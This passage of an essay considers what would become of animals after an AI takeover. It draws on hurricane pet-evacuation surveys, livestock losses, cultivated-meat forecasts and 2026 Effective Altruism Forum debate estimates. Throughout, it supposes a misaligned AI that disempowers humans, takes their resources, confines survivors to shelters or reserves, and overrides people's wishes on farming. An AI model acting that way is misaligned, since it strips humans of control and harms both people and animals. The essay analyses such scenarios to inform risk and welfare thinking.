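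Buyers who cared about nature could also add to what others were already paying. In the example where buyers offer 10 trillionths for the Earth, the AI would do better to leave the planet alone if conservationists added another 8. They would not have to pay for the whole planet, because other buyers wanted people to live there. But people who think most wild lives are miserable might refuse to contribute, or pay the AI to do something else with the animals.

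### A rule that the strong spare the weak

Some writers hope for a general norm that the strong spare the weak, instead of separate contracts. An AI that has conquered the Earth may one day meet something stronger, and would then want to be spared itself. If sparing the weak now makes others more likely to do the same, the AI has a reason to do it. *Message to Any Future AI* proposes a "great universal deal" among people, AIs, aliens and the owners of simulations, which would encourage them to preserve life. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* adds that simulators might keep evidence of the outside world out of even the mathematics and logic an AI relied on, so the AI could never be sure that nobody was testing how it treated the weak.

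Such a norm would cover a cow as fully as a person. If it protected only those who had followed it themselves, it might even favor the cow, because people have mostly eaten the weaker animals they had power over.

Nobody has defined who counts as weak under this norm. One critic of the karma tests asked whether the AI would have to preserve every rock. Soares doubts the norm has much force anyway, because he expects few powerful minds to punish an AI for betraying the helpless. Those few would also have to offer the AI more than it gained by the betrayal.

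An AI might instead spare only beings able to bargain, meaning those that predict the AI's choices and base their own on that prediction. This is closer to how acausal trade works, and it would exclude every animal. By Soares's standard, it would also exclude people as they are now, because they cannot read an AI's mind. People might still qualify through their counterparts in other branches, who could one day predict AIs well and give them something in return. Cows presumably have no counterparts who could do this, so someone else would have to bargain for them.

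## What surviving people would do with animals

If an AI cared only about people, the best hope for most species would be protection by the people it spared. The reader who objected to plex's confidence argued that survivors with even a tiny share of the resources could easily preserve some nature.

"Easily" is fair if the survivors really control such a share. So little of the Sun's light reaches the Earth that people who controlled a thousandth of one star's output could light 2 million planets like this one. *Animals will be ok if humans are ok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in a similar way that people care about animals and that 1% of extreme abundance is still extreme abundance. But survivors could preserve nature only if:

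1. some nature is left, or they can rebuild it;
2. they control resources and do not merely live on them;
3. enough of them want animals;
4. the AI lets them keep animals.

### Living on resources without controlling them

A comment on Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes shows how an AI could value people highly and still give them almost nothing. In its example, the AI loses one unit of value for each human death, and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses itself but only 10 from each star it gives to people. Keeping all 8.2 billion people alive would then be worth 8.2 million stars to it. But it would lose 990 units by giving them even one star, so it would provide only what they needed to stay alive and perhaps be happy.

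The numbers are arbitrary. Greenblatt estimates that uploading everyone would take at least a billion stars' worth of resources, so the AI would have to value each life over 100 times more before it saved anyone. Even then, it would have no reason to give people a star of their own. Prisoners are in a similar position today, since the state feeds and houses them but they need the state's permission to keep a dog.

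Survivors could also gain control too late. If the AI gave them a share of its resources only after its industrial expansion, the forests and reefs would already be dead. Survivors would have to rebuild from whatever animals, seeds, frozen cells or genomes someone had kept, which would be hard without the AI's help. The crew of Biosphere 2 started with living plants and animals and still lost more than a third of the species.

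| | Shelter | Reserve | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature that is left | Only what someone brought in or stored | Whatever lives on the reserve | Only scans or stored genomes |
| What people control | Perhaps some floor space and food | Land, water and what grows there | Computing power, if the AI allots them any |
| Animals they would probably ask for | Mostly pets | Pets, livestock and some wildlife | Pets and scenery |
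| Why the AI might refuse | Animals need space, food and cooling | It wants the land | Emulated animals use computing power |

Surviving people would be most likely to preserve nature on a reserve, where they could do so just by leaving some of the land alone. On a small, crowded enclave, hungry survivors might plow up the last wild habitat for food. In a shelter, people would have to ask the AI for room for each animal, and they would probably ask for the animals they already knew. In a simulation, they could ask for emulated animals or lifelike scenery, but neither would preserve living forests outside it.

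### How much people want their pets with them

People keep about a billion dogs and cats as companions, or one for every eight people. Hurricanes give some evidence of what owners would risk for them, because people ordered to evacuate have often had to choose between safety and a pet. When Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf Coast in August 2005, one woman having chemotherapy stayed home with her two dogs, and floodwater drove her to the second floor. Her sister, a veterinarian, told the story to The Spokesman-Review.

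Journalists have exaggerated how common such choices were. WGCU (2025), a public broadcaster in Florida, reported that nearly half of the people who did not evacuate stayed because of a pet. It cited a survey for the Fritz Institute (2006), an organization that works on disaster relief, but that survey found something weaker. Interviewers questioned 1,089 adults from Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama online, by phone or in person, between November 2005 and January 2006. Of these people, 42% had stayed behind. Many of them had no way to leave or nowhere to go, and only 32% of those who stayed had chosen to. Pets were a reason for 44% of the people who had chosen to stay, so the share of everyone who stayed was

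0.32 × 0.44 ≈ 14%

Many in this group also had other reasons, since 82% of those who chose to stay did not want to leave their homes. But WGCU reports that between 150,000 and 200,000 people did not evacuate, and if 14% of them stayed at least partly for a pet, that is over 20,000 people.

Gallup got a much lower figure when it interviewed a random sample of 1,510 people who had applied to the Red Cross for help, in September and October 2005. Of the 492 who had not left before the storm, only 5% said they had stayed to protect property, possessions or animals, while 40% had not expected the storm to be so bad. Part of the difference may be because Gallup let people answer in their own words, and people who do so often give only their main reason. A fifth of the whole sample had lost a pet or had to abandon one.

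People are also more likely to say they would stay for a pet than to do it. Two weeks after the storm, Zogby (2005) polled 3,185 adults nationwide, and 61% of pet owners said they would be likely to refuse an evacuation order if they could not take their pets. In the Fritz Institute's survey, only about 6% of all respondents had stayed at least partly for a pet. The figures are not directly comparable, because the Fritz survey included people without pets and owners who were able to take theirs. But the gap is large enough to suggest that most owners would eventually enter a shelter without their dog if they would otherwise die.

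A minority would refuse to be rescued without their animals. According to WGCU, some people on flooded rooftops turned down a helicopter rescue because the crew would not take their animals. An AI that wanted people's consent would probably find it easier to take the animals too than to change their owners' minds, but one that only wanted people alive could take the owners by force and leave the animals behind.

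Even if the AI let dogs into a shelter with their owners, the dogs might die out first. Many owners neuter their pets, so a shelter that admitted only existing pets could have very few left after 20 years. People would also have to persuade the AI to allow breeding.

After Katrina, Congress passed the *Pets Evacuation and Transportation Standards Act of 2006*. It requires emergency planners to consider "the needs of individuals with household pets and service animals," and allows federal money to go to emergency shelters that take people with their animals. It also lets federal agencies help rescue and care for the animals. Most of the law is about people who have pets, so it protects animals indirectly, and a stray dog has a much weaker claim under it than a dog with an owner. The law does not mention livestock.

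### What happens to livestock in a flood

Farmers rarely evacuate most of their animals. When Hurricane Florence flooded North Carolina in September 2018, rescuers and owners got just over a thousand animals out, while about 4 million poultry and 5,500 hogs died, according to *North Carolina recovers from Florence* (2018), an article from the American Veterinary Medical Association. Officials were unsure how many chickens had died and raised their estimate from 1.7 million to 3.4 million, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

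The main obstacle was the size of the farms. *Why Millions of Farm Animals Drowned During the Hurricanes* (2018), from the animal welfare group ASPCA, points out that a single farm may confine tens of thousands of animals and has virtually no way to move them. Moving them would also have saved little money. The expected livestock losses were $23.1 million, or less than $6 per dead animal, so hiring a truck would often have cost more than the animals were worth.

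People moving into an AI's shelter might bring a few hens for eggs or a favorite horse, but probably few would refuse to enter because the AI had left 20,000 chickens in a shed. Unlike most dog owners, who want to keep a particular dog, most people who eat chicken want only the meat. If the AI could supply the meat some other way, they would lose that reason to keep chickens.

### Whether farming would continue

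Farmed animals exist because people breed them, so farming after a takeover would depend on how much power people kept. A participant in the *AGI and animals discussion thread*, part of a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, argued that a misaligned AI would probably end farming when it killed or disempowered people. This seems right for an AI that runs the world for its own purposes. It would not eat meat and could find better uses for corn than feeding chickens, so it would have no reason to keep factory farms running unless it had some very unusual aim.

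*AI does not absolve us of helping animals* describes a future in which people lose most of their agency but animal farming continues. A few companies run everything, and people spend their days watching endless AI-made entertainment. People still eat meat and companies still sell it, so nobody has a reason to close the farms.

People on a reserve of their own might also want to keep farming animals and be able to do so. If the AI left them Australia, they would already have cattle, sheep and chickens. There are about three farmed land animals alive for every person, so 10 million survivors who farmed as people do now would keep about 30 million. They would keep fewer if the reserve were crowded, because crops feed more people from the same land, but might keep more if they had plenty of room, since cattle and sheep can live on grass that people cannot eat.

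Survivors might farm differently, however. Large indoor farms need a steady supply of feed, electricity and medicine, which the AI might not provide. People would then go back to keeping small flocks outdoors. This could be much better for the chickens, although both they and their owners could starve in a bad winter.

#### If the AI supplied the meat

An AI that fed people itself would have a reason not to farm animals. *AI does not absolve us of helping animals* cites an estimate that about two calories of grain go into each calorie of chicken. The AI could keep more energy for itself by giving people the grain, or by giving them meat grown from cells if that took less energy than raising chickens.

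Surviving people might keep farming animals even if they could make meat without them. *AI probably won’t make factory farms obsolete* gives a 32% chance that AI will make factory farms obsolete, assuming humans continue to exist. It multiplies an 80% chance that someone develops meat without animals by a 40% chance that most meat is then made that way. The essay argues that the technology needed for such meat would also make farming cheaper. If a year's supply of meat cost a millionaire $10 from animals and $10.25 without them, the millionaire would ignore the price and buy whichever they liked more. That could well be the meat from animals, since many people prefer food that seems natural.

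Lee Wall, a participant in the debate's *AGI & Animals Symposium*, was much more confident that factory farming would end. Wall put the chance above 85% that it would not exist 100 years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or surpasses people at almost all mental tasks. Wall reasoned that the best possible way to make meat, or something tastier, probably does not involve keeping animals in horrible conditions. The disagreement is mostly about whether people only want the taste of meat or also care where it comes from.

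Both forecasts assume that people can choose what to eat. After a takeover, an AI could ban raising animals and offer only cultivated meat, and few people would refuse it for long. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, expects institutions and consumers to hold cultivated meat back even if AI removes the scientific obstacles. An AI that had seized power, however, would not need a regulator's permission. Religious rules might still matter to the people it fed, but *TAI driven clean meat won't solve the problem* reports that a leading authority on Islamic law approved cultivated meat in May 2025, subject to conditions.

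People also raise animals for purposes other than their own food. A comment on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* lists pets, feed for pets, fur and medical research, among others. Survivors who had given up farmed meat might still farm fish or chickens to feed their cats, unless the AI also made cat food.

#### If the AI forbade farming

An AI that cared about all sentient beings might close factory farms against people's wishes. Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, guesses that an AI trained on a document like Anthropic's constitution for Claude would not ban factory farming if the people it served objected. He also doubts that anyone should build an AI that would, because an AI willing to impose its ethics on people could be catastrophic if its ethics were even slightly wrong. A misaligned AI that had taken over would be less likely to defer to people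 about farming, because it would already have overridden them on a much larger matter.

The AI's motive would affect whether people could keep farming animals. An AI that cared only about people would probably let them. An AI that wanted to help every weak agent get what it wanted would have to choose between what the farmer wants and what the hen wants. Some people would object to giving up animal farming even if they had plenty of other food. The symposium's participants mentioned people who might want to keep it for its cultural or historical value.

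The AI could end most animal farming quickly without killing any animals itself. If it banned breeding and let farmers slaughter the animals they had, nearly all the world's meat chickens would be gone within about two months, because farmers slaughter them so young. If it banned slaughter as well, someone would have to feed and house billions of animals until they died of old age. Whether the AI banned slaughter might depend on whether it cared about the animals' lives or only disliked farming.

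### Whether survival would benefit the animals

Survival may not be good for the animals that survive, and many people would say it is not good for a hen in a cage. The question is harder to settle for wild animals. Some people conclude that typical wild lives contain more suffering than pleasure because most wild animals die young. Others reply that a very short life may contain little experience of any kind, and that nobody knows how to weigh a painful death against the ordinary days before it. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at Wild Animal Initiative, thinks it somewhat more likely than not that bad experiences outweigh good ones among wild animals, but says he is very uncertain.

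Whether most wild animals' lives are worth living affects how one should rank these AIs. Someone who thinks most of those lives are miserable might believe that uploading people and boiling the oceans would be better for wild animals in the long run than leaving the Earth alone. People who think most of those lives are worth living would see boiling the oceans as the worst thing that had ever happened to wild animals. Many conservationists would reach the same judgment without weighing pleasure against suffering.

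The Effective Altruism Forum held a related debate from March 23 to 29, 2026, on the motion "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals" (*AGI & Animals Debate Week*, 2026). During the week, one participant in the discussion thread noticed a slight majority against the motion, with one cluster of voters who mostly disagreed, another who slightly agreed, and very few who mostly agreed.

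Eckerström Liedholm put the chance at around 30%. He expects that an AI that is good for people will probably share the values of an average person today, and those values allow factory farming and mostly ignore suffering in the wild. If the AI then fixed those values permanently, people would have no chance to become more considerate. Dickens arrived at 70%. He gave a 30% chance to futures in which researchers solve alignment thoroughly, with an 80% chance that the result is good for animals. He gave a 15% chance to futures in which something like today's methods turns out to work, with a 50% chance for animals. His estimate is the average over those futures:

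(0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) ÷ (0.30 + 0.15) = 70%

Neither figure is an estimate of how animals would do after a takeover. Eckerström Liedholm counts AGI as going well for humans only if they are at least as well off as they are now, which would rule out most outcomes where people survive in shelters or small reserves. His main worry is that an AI would be faithful to people's values, but a misaligned AI would follow its own. So multiplying his 30% by Greenblatt's 75% chance that humanity avoids extinction after a takeover would be a mistake.

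He also says AGI goes well for animals only if their good experiences outweigh their bad ones and the balance is clearly better than it is today. If an AI left the planet exactly as it is, every species would survive, but the outcome would fail his test because the balance would not have improved.

An AI takeover also changes one of the largest risks that the debate's participants discussed, that people will carry animals to other planets. One symposium participant, who assumed that most wild lives are bad, put the chance that a misaligned AI would let animals spread through space at 0.1% or less, and thought an AI friendly to humans was at least ten times as likely to allow it. If most wild lives are bad, even a small chance of filling many planets with suffering animals could outweigh everything that happens on Earth. Survivors confined to a reserve on Earth could still farm badly, hunt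 and cut down forests, but they could not take animals to other planets.
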